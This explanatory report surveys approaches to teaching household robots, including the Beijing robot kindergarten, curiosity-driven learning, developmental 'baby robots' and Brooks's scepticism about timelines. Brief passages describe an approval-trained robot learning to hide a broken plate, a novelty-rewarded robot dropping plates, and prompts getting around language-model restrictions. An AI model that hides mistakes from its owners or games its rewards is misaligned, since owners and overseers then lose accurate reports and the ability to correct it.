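On 1 September 2026, Sutton's Openmind team and Tashan Technology, a Chinese company that makes touch sensors, opened a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing's Shougang Park. In the Chinese news report *机器人在北京上“幼儿园”*, Chen (2026) describes more than ten robots of various shapes learning there. Before the robots start, staff modify their bodies to withstand falls and cover them with electronic skin, a layer of touch sensors.

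The kindergarten has three areas. In the test area, sensors in the robots' fingertips measure temperature and the strength and direction of forces, and sensors on their limbs and bodies detect collisions. Hou Guangdong, Tashan's vice-president of research and development, says the robots can pick up tofu and crisps without breaking them. The learning area has ball-pit balls and other objects, mostly soft, like those infants first handle. When nothing around a robot gives it immediate feedback, it can generate its own reward and explore out of curiosity.

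In the interaction area, Hou wants robots to learn from others, as children do when they watch their parents and copy their friends, and to carry large objects together without human instructions. So the kindergarten does include imitation, but at a later stage, and the robot decides what to do with what it sees. This fits Sutton's view that children learn to control their bodies before they learn much from other people.

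The clearest result so far comes from a small spider-like robot. In *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*, Zhang (2026) cites Kris De Asis, a senior researcher at Openmind, as saying that the robot learnt to move forward in about 40 minutes without prior knowledge. Zhang also saw robots repeat movements and adjust them after feedback, and Chen describes robots running on a track and climbing over low obstacles. Robots can arrive already able to walk, so it is hard to say how much of this they learnt at the kindergarten. Picking up tofu shows that the skin is sensitive, but engineers could also program a gentle grip without the robot having to learn it.

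Much of the rest is still a plan. Hou describes learning by watching, and carrying things together, as goals. Beijing Daily's *A Kindergarten for Robots to Debut in Shijingshan* (2026) said before the opening that the robots would progress from awareness of their own bodies to complex tasks with tools, and that the partners would also work on factory inspection, precise assembly and logistics. De Asis and Hou have prepared seven joint research projects, according to *“로봇도 유치원 다닌다”…中 베이징에 ‘로봇 유치원’ 개원*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The projects will use cheap robots that are easy to maintain, and encourage them to explore by themselves.

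The people running the kindergarten are fairly cautious about it. De Asis told Zhang that learning this way is slower than imitation and that the choice is between long-term and near-term benefits. He called the spider's task narrow and said a humanoid has much more to deal with, including balance, energy use and temperature. Hou told Chen that the kindergarten is still exploratory and that the team will change its plans as the technology develops. The kindergarten is also a small part of Chinese robotics. By the end of June, China had more than 70 robot training grounds in use, and Hou says such places mainly have robots imitate people.

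### Whether exploration is too slow and too dangerous

The main objection to this approach is that a complex robot would take far too long to discover anything useful by trial and error, and would break itself or hurt someone in the meantime. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team made this point about random exploration. Suppose a chore requires ten correct choices in a row, each from 18 options, and the robot gets a reward only at the end. Choosing at random, it would need about 3.6 trillion attempts on average to succeed, which would take over 100,000 years at one attempt per second.

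Sutton's side can reply that robots don't have to explore blindly. Even the Atari robot, which began with no demonstrations, mostly took the action it rated highest. Rewards for novelty or progress can encourage a robot to learn the early steps of a chore before it has ever completed the whole task, and Sutton accepts that a robot could begin with a copy of what another has learnt. But in the experiments described here, each of these remedies has worked only on fairly simple problems, and a robot rewarded for novelty may learn to drop plates rather than stack them.

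How dangerous a robot's mistakes are depends partly on its body. Javed and colleagues went through several versions of their robot because plastic gears wore out and screws came loose. They switched to motors with metal gears and used thread-locking compound on the screws. They also made the robot's movements smoother, because its jerky pushes were wearing out the joystick, and added a "reflex" that stops a motor and briefly switches off its force when it draws too much current. The learning software can't override this reflex, so it can make mistakes without burning out a motor. After these changes, the team used the robot continuously for weeks without significant wear. Soft objects and tougher bodies serve a similar purpose in Beijing. De Asis told Zhang that a robot must be able to make mistakes in order to learn.

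However, protecting a joystick motor is much easier than protecting a humanoid robot on a staircase, or a toddler near the robot. A reflex that cuts the power could make a walking robot fall over. Larger robots would need to practise somewhere safe first, and what they learnt there would still have to work in a home.

Pantograph, a robotics company, plans to address the problem differently, by having thousands of small, cheap robots explore. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would collect 8,000 hours of experience daily, while one robot working around the clock would need eleven months to collect as much. Breaking one would also cost little. This could work well for basic knowledge, such as how objects roll, tip over and get stuck. Whether it would help a larger robot load a dishwasher is less clear, since the Atari robot's skills suffered when they moved to another body of the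 same design. A thousand robots that each play for a day also don't gain the same experience as one robot that has built on its earlier lessons for three years.

A robot could also save time by planning. If it learnt a model of how its world works, it could test actions in that model and try only the promising ones in reality. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody in the field has yet shown a machine that learns such a model and then plans with it. Javed made the narrower claim that this hasn't been shown with models built on concepts the machine discovered for itself. An important part of the answer to the objection is therefore still a research problem. Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than current ones before they perform better. This would explain why big companies avoid them, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a promising method from one that doesn't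 work.

### What the programme would have to achieve by 2030

Sutton's programme aims at the strong version of the scenario, in which one robot learns for years. The kindergarten's first two areas are closer to the beginning of the middle version. Learning to move forward in 40 minutes is only an early step towards a toddler's abilities.

Success would help with the weak version too. Javed complained to Sequoia Capital that when a company updates one shared model with data from all its users, his lessons compete with everyone else's. He would rather teach his own copy something specific. The owner who wants wooden spoons kept out of the dishwasher has the same problem, and a robot that could learn safely from one person's corrections would solve it without retraining at the factory.

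To make the strong version plausible by 2030, researchers would need a robot with working arms to learn a long series of tasks in one continuous run over months, with each new task taking less practice because of the earlier ones. The robot would have to do this without losing old skills and without a programmer writing a new reward for every chore. Sutton is confident that forgetting can be solved, calling it "totally curable". He hopes to greatly improve continual learning within a couple of years, partly with continual backpropagation, which keeps adding fresh random units to a network. Even if he is right, a robot that started learning in early 2029 could have at most two years of education by the end of 2030.

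## The view that robots must grow up among people

Richard Sutton wants robots to learn from the consequences of their own actions, with people's help coming later. Developmental roboticists also want robots to learn through their own bodies, but they give people a much larger part from the start. A baby learns with adults' help that cups are for drinking, and that the cup across the table belongs to somebody else. Adults hold the cup for her, name it, and take it away when she bangs it on the table. On this view, a robot needs similar help, through similar stages, before it can understand what people mean and behave acceptably around them.

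If that is right, the way to reach the strong version of the scenario is through the middle one. A pretrained robot might learn many chores and still be impossible to raise like a child, because it would have missed the years in which a child learns what other people want.

### The baby robot proposal

In *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025), roboticists from the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, prefer building "baby" robots to mass-producing one finished design and adjusting each copy to its job. Baby robots would start with a bare minimum of abilities, and designers would leave the rest to the people who will live and work with them.

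Their main reason is a distinction between first-person and third-person knowledge. A model trained on other people's recordings learns which things tend to occur together, while a robot that acts with a goal and sees what happens can find out what causes what. In recordings of people using a dishwasher, for example, someone nearly always shuts the door and presses a button before the machine starts. A robot that presses the button just once with the door open learns that the door has to be shut. In an earlier paper, *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents* (2024), the same three wrote that AI treats a chair as a three-dimensional shape, whereas the kind of robot they propose would treat it as the goal of sitting down.

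Sandini and colleagues also want the baby robot to remember selectively. It would store individual episodes that were surprising or involved a teacher, and rebuild the relevant one when a similar situation arose. Before acting, it would run the action through a model of its own body to predict what might happen. They expect this to take far less data and computing power than a large pretrained model. The robot could still consult such a model once it had enough experience to use the answer.

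Sandini and colleagues think a teacher could understand a robot's mistakes more easily if the robot had learnt roughly as people do, and could then correct them in a form the robot could use. They believe this would allow the teacher to teach a robot whether to do something, as well as how, according to the teacher's own values. They compare this to training a dog, which works even though dog and owner communicate poorly.

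Dogs learn well from people without going through a human infancy, which suggests that teacher and learner need much less in common than the proposal assumes.

Some of the arguments against pretrained robots are also dated. Sandini and colleagues cite a 2024 talk in which the roboticist Dieter Fox pointed out that robots trained on many demonstrations could fail when an object moved slightly or the tablecloth changed. Since then, π0.7 has usually managed to fold shirts with unfamiliar arms, and π*0.6 has improved through its own attempts, which surely counts as first-person experience. Children also learn a good deal from other people's experience. Sandini and colleagues themselves mention evidence that two-year-olds work out causes by watching other people. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a robot's own experience has to come first than about whether it needs such experience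 at all.

### Pointing, talking and play

Stefik and Price (2024), of the American research centre PARC, propose in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* that a robot should start with a few innate abilities, use them to learn about objects and its own body, and then move on to goals, curiosity, imitation, play and language. These abilities would overlap as they do in children, and each would make the others easier to acquire.

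They illustrate the purpose of the early stages with a toddler who is building a tower of blocks while his father carries an armful of presents to a cupboard. The father stops at the door and looks at the boy, who runs over and opens it. To do the same without being told, a robot would have to see that the man wants the presents inside, that he needs both hands to hold them, and that he will drop some if he reaches for the handle. Much of what people want from a household helper is similarly unspoken, and an owner who had to put every such request into words would soon find it easier to do the work without the robot.

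Stefik and Price identify three gaps between the robots that researchers have raised and the children they are supposed to resemble. The earliest concerns pointing, gaze and gesture. A baby who points at a banana, checks whether her father has noticed, and gets the banana has learnt what communication is for before she can say a word. The second gap is talking, and the third is reading and writing. Robots that can't read and write would each have to work out for themselves what people have already written down.

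A sceptic could ask why a robot should develop in stages when language models already have the abilities of the final stage. Stefik and Price answer that these models were trained on text without information about where it came from or whether to trust it, and cannot check it against experience. Children learn to be suspicious on the playground, where others tease them and tell them things that aren't true. But the criticism applies best to a model that only handles text. A pretrained robot can test the claim that a pan is too big for the dishwasher by trying to put it in, provided it has some way to retain the result.

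Play is a large part of the plan. At a children's museum in Tacoma, Washington, children float boats and ducks through connected trays of water. They learn how currents work, copy older children and share the toys. Stefik and Price would like to put robot children in such a room, with adults and perhaps human children. Futurism reports that Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, fears that current training can teach a robot one way of doing one task without the curiosity to adapt to a new one. She similarly suggested that we may really need "robots that have childhoods", with somewhere safe to play, like a day-care centre. The robot kindergarten in Beijing is a first step in this direction.

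Gopnik's suggestion fits her view of today's AI as a cultural technology rather than a form of intelligence, which she discusses in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). Writing and print are also cultural technologies, because they pass on what people already know. A robot that relied entirely on such a technology would be well informed but might be poor at discovering anything new.

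### What robot children have learnt so far

Researchers have been trying to raise robots for about thirty years. In the 1990s, Rodney Brooks and his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Cog, a humanoid upper body with cameras for eyes. It learnt to follow moving things with its eyes and to reach for what it saw, and it could turn a crank and play with a Slinky. The work ended in the early 2000s, when Cog was still far from a toddler's abilities.

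Its best-known successor is the iCub, a humanoid the size of a small child, which Sandini's institute developed with European partners. In the Genoa group's experiments, humanoids have learnt to draw shapes and have used their experience with objects to infer something close to Archimedes' principle, which explains why things float or sink. These are impressive results, but they came from separate experiments. Sandini and colleagues say their group has worked on such building blocks for more than a decade and still lacks a framework that would combine them. So no single robot has learnt to reach, then to draw, then to reason about floating, with each lesson helping the next, as the middle version requires.

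ITALK, a European project that used the iCub robot to study how a robot might learn to speak, stopped at a stage comparable to that of a child of about two, according to Stefik and Price. They add that its robots played only by themselves, so they never had a reason to point something out to another robot or agree on whose turn it was. Overall, they wrote, developmental systems as of 2024 had not got beyond the level of children too young to be toddlers. Presumably a robot could match a few of a two-year-old's language skills in an experiment while falling far short in everything else.

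In January 2024, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence presented Tong Tong, a virtual girl that it likened to a child of three or four. In the institute's demonstrations, Tong Tong lived in a simulated home, where it straightened a crooked picture and fetched a towel to wipe up spilt milk without being told to. Three-year-olds do decide to clean up messes nobody has mentioned. But handling a wet towel is much easier in a simulation, so the demonstrations are weak evidence that a physical robot could do the same.

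This is little to show for thirty years, though useful robots were only one of the aims. Developmental roboticists often build robots to test theories about children, and *From Babies to Robots* is about what the field has contributed to psychology. A robot that makes the same mistakes as a child can be a successful test of a theory even if it is no use for housework.

### Curious robots in Okinawa

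The strongest recent result in the field comes from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, examines how a learner can come to understand commands it has never heard. A child who knows "blue" and "cup", for example, can fetch the blue cup the first time someone asks for it.

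Their robots existed only in a physics simulator. Each looked like a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm with two joints, touch sensors and a camera that produced a picture of 16 by 16 pixels. A command consisted of a verb, a colour and a shape, as in "push left magenta dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands, and Tinker and colleagues trained the robots on only 60 of them. Every attempt went as follows:

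1. The simulator places two objects at random. One of them is the object in the command.
2. The robot receives the command and has 30 steps in which to carry it out.
3. A network called the forward model predicts what the robot will see and feel next, and revises its view of the situation when the real sensations arrive.
4. If the robot achieves any of the possible goals, a second voice names it, even if it isn't the one in the command. A robot that bumps the wrong object forwards therefore hears what it has just done.
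5. The robot earns a reward if it carries out the command, and the attempt ends. The software then trains the networks on a batch of 32 stored attempts.

The robots also earned a curiosity reward. Leaving out some details, the network that chose the movements learnt to maximise this sum:

score = D(q‖p) + r + H

Here p is what the robot expected before an observation, q is its revised view afterwards, and D measures how far the observation changed its view. The second term, r, is the reward for carrying out the command, and H is higher when the movements are more varied. As a simplified example, suppose the robot thinks a pole is equally likely to fall or stay up when the arm hits it. Seeing the pole fall makes the robot certain of the outcome, so D is ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69. Once the robot is 99% sure that the pole will fall, seeing it fall gives a D of only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01,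 so the robot gains little from knocking it over again.

The movement network is trained to increase D, while the forward model learns to reduce it by predicting better. The robot therefore keeps moving on to things it can't yet predict. Halfway through training, the robots often ignored the command and seemed to play. In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker says they knocked objects over although none of the tasks required it.

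The main results concern commands that the robots had not met in training. Each figure is an average over ten robots.

| Possible commands | Curiosity reward | Training rounds | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | No | 60,000 | 41% |
| 180 | Yes | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| 180 | No | 120,000 | 80.8% |
| 48 | Yes | 60,000 | 29% |

Herald Business reported a more than twofold gap in performance between robots with curiosity (85.1%) and those without it (41%), which was accurate at that point in training. But the robots without curiosity nearly caught up when they had twice as long, so curiosity mostly saved time. Halving the time would still matter a lot for a robot whose teacher has limited patience.

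The company of a speaking adult may have helped too. The most curious robots earned rewards for surprises in what the second voice said, as well as in what they saw and felt. This is the experiment's nearest equivalent to a parent who chats about whatever the baby is doing, but it isn't very close because the robot can't ask the voice anything.

The last row of the table shows that a smaller vocabulary made it much harder to understand new commands. Tinker and colleagues suggest that the training a robot needs may grow with the number of words (17 in the large vocabulary) rather than the number of combinations (180). That would make robots easier to teach, since the number of combinations rises quickly as words are added. However, each verb in the large vocabulary appeared in about ten training commands, compared with about four in the small one, and this extra practice could account for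 some of the improvement.

The robots resembled children most closely when the researchers introduced exceptions. English-speaking children often say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed" once they notice that most verbs take "-ed", and later return to "went". Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" meant going near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of the ten robots did well on these commands early on, got worse, and then recovered to a higher level than before. When the researchers trained the robots without the swap, all ten improved steadily on the same two commands.

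The researchers could also see why this happened. Halfway through, the networks represented "watch magenta pillar" much like the other "watch" commands, as though applying the general rule to the exception. By the end, the robot they examined grouped it with the "be near" commands instead. But success on the swapped commands averaged only 51% after 60,000 rounds, and ranged from 5% to 90% between robots.

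Household rules have many exceptions like this. An owner might teach a robot to keep wooden spoons out of the dishwasher, see it obey for a week, and then find the spoons in the machine once the robot has learnt that dirty cutlery goes inside. If robots learn this way, the owner needs to know that some may start following the earlier rule again and others may not.

The evidence for staged growth is more mixed. The robots learnt to push objects left or right later than the other actions, but the other actions all developed at about the same speed, even though some looked simpler than others. Tinker and colleagues say this only partly supports their expectation that simple actions come first.

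The fully trained robots could also carry out a command by looking once and then acting on what they predicted they would see. A half-trained robot wandered off towards an object that did not exist when it tried this. Acting on predictions resembles the mental rehearsal that Sandini and colleagues want, and it goes some way towards the planning that Sutton says is missing. But the trained robots followed one imagined sequence of events rather than comparing several and choosing the best.

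The robots had no hands, never dealt with more than two objects at once, and chose among six verbs. They made about 60,000 attempts, so if a physical robot took a minute over each, including putting the objects back, it would need about 1,000 hours to learn skills that are simple for a toddler. Tinker and colleagues acknowledge that learning was slow, and that their robots had neither the months of sensing and moving that precede a child's first words nor a carer who adjusts to the learner. In the institute's announcement, Tani says the robots "are not thinking like children". The study provides good support for including curiosity and varied language in a robot's upbringing, but it involved no people, so it doesn't test whether the robot has to grow up among them.

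### Whether manners can come from text

The strong version requires good manners as well as skill, and developmental roboticists think pretrained robots will fail at manners. Morasso (2026), in *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*, argues that people become sensitive to right and wrong because they have bodies, develop from infancy, and live with others. The large models behind today's robots lack all three, so he calls them disembodied and "ethically agnostic", however much information they were trained on.

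He considers two ways engineers might add ethics to such a model. They could choose training data with an ethical slant, or attach a system of values to the finished model to steer what it does. He rejects both because he thinks neither guarantees reliable and consistent behaviour when the robot acts entirely on its own. He also points out that several organisations have published principles for AI without agreeing on a common framework.

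Even if Morasso is right about how people acquire morals, a machine may not have to acquire them the same way. An upbringing also can't provide the guarantee he demands, since some people who grow up with bodies and families still turn out cruel. A robot that learnt its values at home would learn the family's bad ones too.

One objection to Morasso is that language models already absorb norms from text. They are trained on novels, advice columns and court judgments, in which people praise, blame and apologise. A robot built on such a model should be able to predict fairly well what most people consider rude. Morasso himself cites work by Mazeika and colleagues on values that emerge in models during training, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models are ethically agnostic.

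But a robot can know a norm and still break it. Drechsler and Plump cite research on language models showing that clever prompts can get around their restrictions, and that fine-tuning can unintentionally make them less safe. The second finding is worrying for robot education, because engineers currently use fine-tuning to make a robot's lessons last. If the problem carries over to robots, an owner who teaches one to clear the table faster could unknowingly make it less careful about a child's fingers.

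Some manners are also hard to learn from text. A model can learn from reading that it should give way to a pushchair, but not how far to step back on a narrow pavement or how slowly to move to avoid startling the parent. Sandini and colleagues expect much of what matters in working with people to lie in touch and gesture, which large collections of text and video may not capture. This is a good argument for practice among people but a weaker one for starting from infancy, since a pretrained robot could get the same practice and would already know to give way.

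Neither Morasso nor Sandini and colleagues report an experiment that could settle whether robots must grow up among people. One such experiment would put a robot raised among people and a pretrained one in the same unfamiliar situations, such as a crowded lift or a family argument, and ask bystanders which behaved better. No raised robot is yet capable enough to take part.

### Teaching a robot to behave

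In *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018), Rolf, Crook and Steil argued that researchers spent too much effort on moral dilemmas about which people themselves disagree. They proposed a more modest goal for developmental robotics, which was to ask what behaviour other people find socially acceptable. On their roadmap, a robot would learn this from social rewards, such as signs of approval. They thought simple reward and punishment would not be enough, so they proposed giving robots something like needs, which would connect those rewards to goals that a robot could pursue and talk about. The paper offers questions and possible experiments rather than a trained robot, but it describes the kind of conduct the strong version calls for. A household robot needs to follow everyday norms, such as not walking in on someone in the bathroom, but it doesn't need to solve dilemmas that divide philosophers.

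However, approval is an unreliable guide, because a robot that learns to please people may learn to hide a broken plate. The teacher therefore has to reward honesty even when the news is bad, as parents try to do, but may not always notice when a reward is due.

Aydin and colleagues propose "model raising", which borrows from childhood by conveying values from the first step of training, but does not give the model a body. As Drechsler and Plump describe it, engineers would rewrite the training text as the experiences of one continuing "I", including dealings with other people. A model might then read about breaking a promise as something it had done and regretted. This would answer part of Morasso's objection, since values would no longer be an afterthought. He would presumably reply that a written childhood is still third-person knowledge, even when it is told in the first person.

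Drechsler and Plump add explicit rules that a program can check, because values that a model has picked up from experience are hard to inspect. Their "Formal Raising" gives each rule a priority, which in their example is 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. To choose between two actions, the program starts with the highest priority and works down until one action breaks fewer rules than the other. If a violent man asks a robot where someone is hiding, a truthful answer breaks the rule on protecting life, while a lie breaks only the rule on truthfulness. The program therefore chooses the lie, without needing an exception written for this case.

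A few rules, such as the ban on discrimination, override all the ranked ones. If two actions break the same rules, the program reports that it can't decide, and a teacher can turn the case into a new lesson. This is one of the scheme's more attractive features, because it would direct the teacher's limited time to situations where the robot needs help.

Drechsler and Plump have built a small demonstration program in C, with no robot and no trained model. Someone has to tell the program that an action endangers life or breaks a confidence. A household robot would have to recognise this by itself, from a raised voice or a door left open, and they accept that a correct calculation can lead to the wrong action if the robot misreads the situation. Their program could make a robot's priorities clear to its owner, but the robot would still have to learn to interpret social situations.

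### The hardware and the timetable

Morasso expects the kind of robot he proposes to need a different computer. Ordinary computers keep memory and processing apart and carry out instructions in time with a clock. Neuromorphic chips combine memory and processing, as brains do, and their artificial neurons can work in parallel without a common clock. This could allow a robot to learn continuously while using little power. Several such chips exist, and some can learn on the chip itself. But Morasso describes the technology as "still in a maturation phase". Engineers lack standard tools for setting up and debugging the networks, and there is no solid general theory of how to design programs for them. The architecture he suggests building on, which his institute calls Always-On, doesn't yet have a neuromorphic version.

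Baby robots may not have to wait for this hardware, though if they did, only early experiments would be possible by 2030. The Okinawa robots learnt through deep learning in a simulator, and neither curiosity nor a talkative carer obviously requires a special chip. Better chips would matter more for a robot that has to learn all day on a battery.

The larger obstacle is that before a robot's childhood could begin, its makers would have to combine in one body the abilities that thirty years of research have produced separately. In 2025, Sandini and colleagues wrote that baby robots were decades from practical use. They said the same of robots based on large pretrained models, which have since progressed faster than that suggests, so their estimate for baby robots may also be too pessimistic. But that progress came from companies with large budgets and a product to sell, and baby robots have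 attracted no comparable backing.

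## The view that 2030 is too early

Rodney Brooks, who built the humanoid Cog in the 1990s, has become the best-known sceptic about how soon robots will be useful at home. He thinks hands, bodies and dependable products take much longer to develop than people expect after seeing a good demonstration. One company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and another, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of humanoid upper bodies to factories. He also has a commercial interest in the debate. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why anyone would want those when humanoids are about to take over.

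### Brooks's predictions and how they have fared

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Two concern the kind of understanding that a robot raised like a child would need. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his revision from the summer of 2026, leaves both unchanged. He expects a robot that seems "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" no earlier than 2048. He also predicts that in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050, no robot will have any real idea of its own existence or understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does.

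His other predictions about robots are mostly more practical.

| Prediction from 2018 | Original date | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hopes | Very slow progress on hands with jointed fingers |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | No lab demonstration yet; both product dates in doubt |
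| A robot can physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Correct, and the real date is much later |
| A robot can carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | Correct; no plausible demonstration yet |
| An AI system has a continuing existence, in which no day repeats another, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Still open |

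Brooks scored the predictions for 2028 about 18 months early, because he had seen no real progress towards them in more than eight years.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that his predictions have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. For example, he expected that by 2025 people would be using conversational machines that keep track of long-term context. He also expected research on robots for elderly people to attract much more money than it did.

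But some things happened faster than he expected. Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco look like a service he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest, and they arrived eight years sooner. He doesn't count them as that service because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He also didn't foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years and more than 500 times in the next eight. Both cases suggest that complicated hardware can spread quickly once it works.

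The standard that excludes Waymo makes sense for education, though it may seem harsh on a taxi service whose passengers do ride without a driver. If a distant operator steers a robot through loading an unfamiliar dishwasher, the robot may have learnt nothing, even though its owner gets clean plates.

Brooks's record is weaker evidence than it looks. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true however late the thing arrives, so his prediction about robots that help elderly people would be correct whether they arrived in 2028 or 2060. He also scores his own predictions. He was right to distrust the enthusiasts of 2018, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether a robot as attentive as a dog will arrive in 2035 or 2048.

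If he is right about the dog, the middle version will not be possible by 2030, since a toddler who fetches a cup and checks whether her father is pleased is presumably at least as attentive as a dog. His prediction about six-year-olds counts against the strong version, in which a robot has to know what other people want and what they would rather keep private. Neither prediction affects the weak version much, because an owner can teach a robot where the wooden spoons go even if the robot has no devotion to the owner.

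### The argument from touch

Brooks makes a more detailed argument about hands in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025. Robot companies hope to repeat the success of neural networks that learnt to transcribe speech, label pictures and write prose from huge numbers of examples. Brooks points out that engineers prepared those examples carefully. Speech software typically cuts sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and separates each slice into bands of frequencies. These methods came partly from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. There is no comparable tradition for touch, and nobody can record what a hand feels, store it, and play it back to someone else.

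This matters because people rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten her grip on a wet glass before she sees it move.

Brooks also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

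When Brooks wrote the essay, the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots largely on videos of people at work. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did tasks such as folding T-shirts. Such videos show where fingers go but not how hard they press. Teleoperation records at most a little crude information about force. Brooks therefore expects that more data of this kind will not produce skilled hands.

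He also suspects that companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. They usually train a network to choose an action from what the robot senses at that moment, but people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. A robot might therefore have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Brooks's argument about data applies mainly to robots that learn from recordings of people. A robot that practises with sensitive fingers can collect its own touch data. The argument is therefore a weaker objection to Sutton's programme and to baby robots, although both would need touch-sensitive fingers durable enough for the practice.

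Touch may also matter less than the match experiment suggests. The woman did light the match, and few owners would mind if a robot took four times as long as they do to empty the dishwasher overnight. When a reader made a similar point, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing about speed, and that robots will not learn the tasks at all with current methods. He gave another reader a better example, reaching into a bag and finding one object by feel. A camera is not much use for that, or for finding a teaspoon at the bottom of a sink full of cloudy water.

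### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, offered a test of the argument by challenging roboticists to get robots to do fifteen household tasks, with bronze, silver and gold medals in five events. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he explained that robots trained on demonstrations lacked force feedback at the wrist, fine control of their fingers and a sense of touch. He chose tasks he thought would require new techniques, and guessed that hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away. Brooks recommended the challenge in his essay.

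Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company's engineers attempted the tasks three months later. They fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, and needed less than nine hours of recorded data for most tasks.

| Event | What the robots managed | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Opening a self-closing door and going through it | |
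| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out; folding an inside-out T-shirt | Hanging up a dress shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve |
| Tools | Using a key; making a peanut butter sandwich; cleaning a window | |
| Fingertips | Picking up mock dog mess with a bag | Peeling an orange without a tool |
| Wet jobs | Washing a greasy pan; cleaning peanut butter off the gripper; wiping a worktop | |

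On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The engineers changed Holson's set-up in places. Some robots were fixed in position, and the one using the key picked it up from a table instead of taking it from a person.

Holson was astonished. He told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. When he visited the company, he learnt that the robots had no force sensors. Cameras on their wrists showed how much their rubber fingers bent, or how far a knife pressed into the bread, and the robots could apparently infer the forces from that. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints his admission that he had wrongly expected some tasks to need force feedback and others to need hands with many fingers.

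This seriously weakens Brooks's claim that data without touch cannot teach such skills. It is weaker evidence against his formal 2025 prediction that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. At a 52% success rate, a robot would complete three such tasks in a row only about 14% of the time. But Brooks accepts that robots' dexterity may improve markedly by then and still look pathetic beside a person's. That improvement may be enough for an owner who just wants the dishwasher loaded.

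It would still be hard for the owner to teach a robot this way. The sock task alone took about eight hours of data, and Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different sock, table or lighting. He estimates that each step towards wider use takes about ten times as much data, so two steps would turn eight hours into 800. Pretraining on robot data did help a great deal. When the engineers fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model without it, the model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

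Touch sensors are also improving. By January 2026 Figure, whose reliance on video Brooks had criticised, was using touch sensors and palm cameras in a humanoid that carried out 61 actions in four minutes without help. In *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*, Koetsier describes a new hand from the start-up Genesis AI that cracks eggs, separates stacked cups and wraps wires in tape, though he calls it only "supposedly" autonomous. The electronic skin at the Beijing kindergarten is another example. Companies' own demonstrations are poor evidence of how often a hand fails, and Holson says touch sensors are still worse, more delicate and more expensive than cameras. But Figure's adoption of touch sensors suggests that Brooks was right about the value of touch and perhaps too pessimistic about how soon companies would act on it.

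The argument from touch therefore does not undermine the weak version for chores that a camera can follow. It is a more serious objection to the strong version, because general competence includes tasks that depend on touch, such as finding keys in a pocket and helping someone button a coat.

### Falls, wear and price

Even a robot with excellent hands would be hard to teach if nobody could safely stand next to it. Most of today's walking humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to correct every wobble. If a correction fails, the energy from the motors is still in the legs, which can swing very fast into whatever is nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it is walking, which is too far away to teach it a task like making a bed.

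Small humanoids can seem safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. If engineers multiply every length of a robot by s, its mass rises by s³. Brooks estimates that the energy needed to keep it upright rises by the same factor:

energy for the larger robot = s³ × energy for the smaller robot

A robot 50% taller would need about 3.4 (1.5³) times as much energy, and one twice as tall would need eight times as much. Its legs would also have to be proportionally thicker, adding still more weight, because their strength depends on their cross-section, which grows only with the square of the robot's height. The energy of a fall grows even faster. A robot twice as tall would hit the floor with about 16 times the energy, because it would be eight times as heavy and have twice as far to fall.

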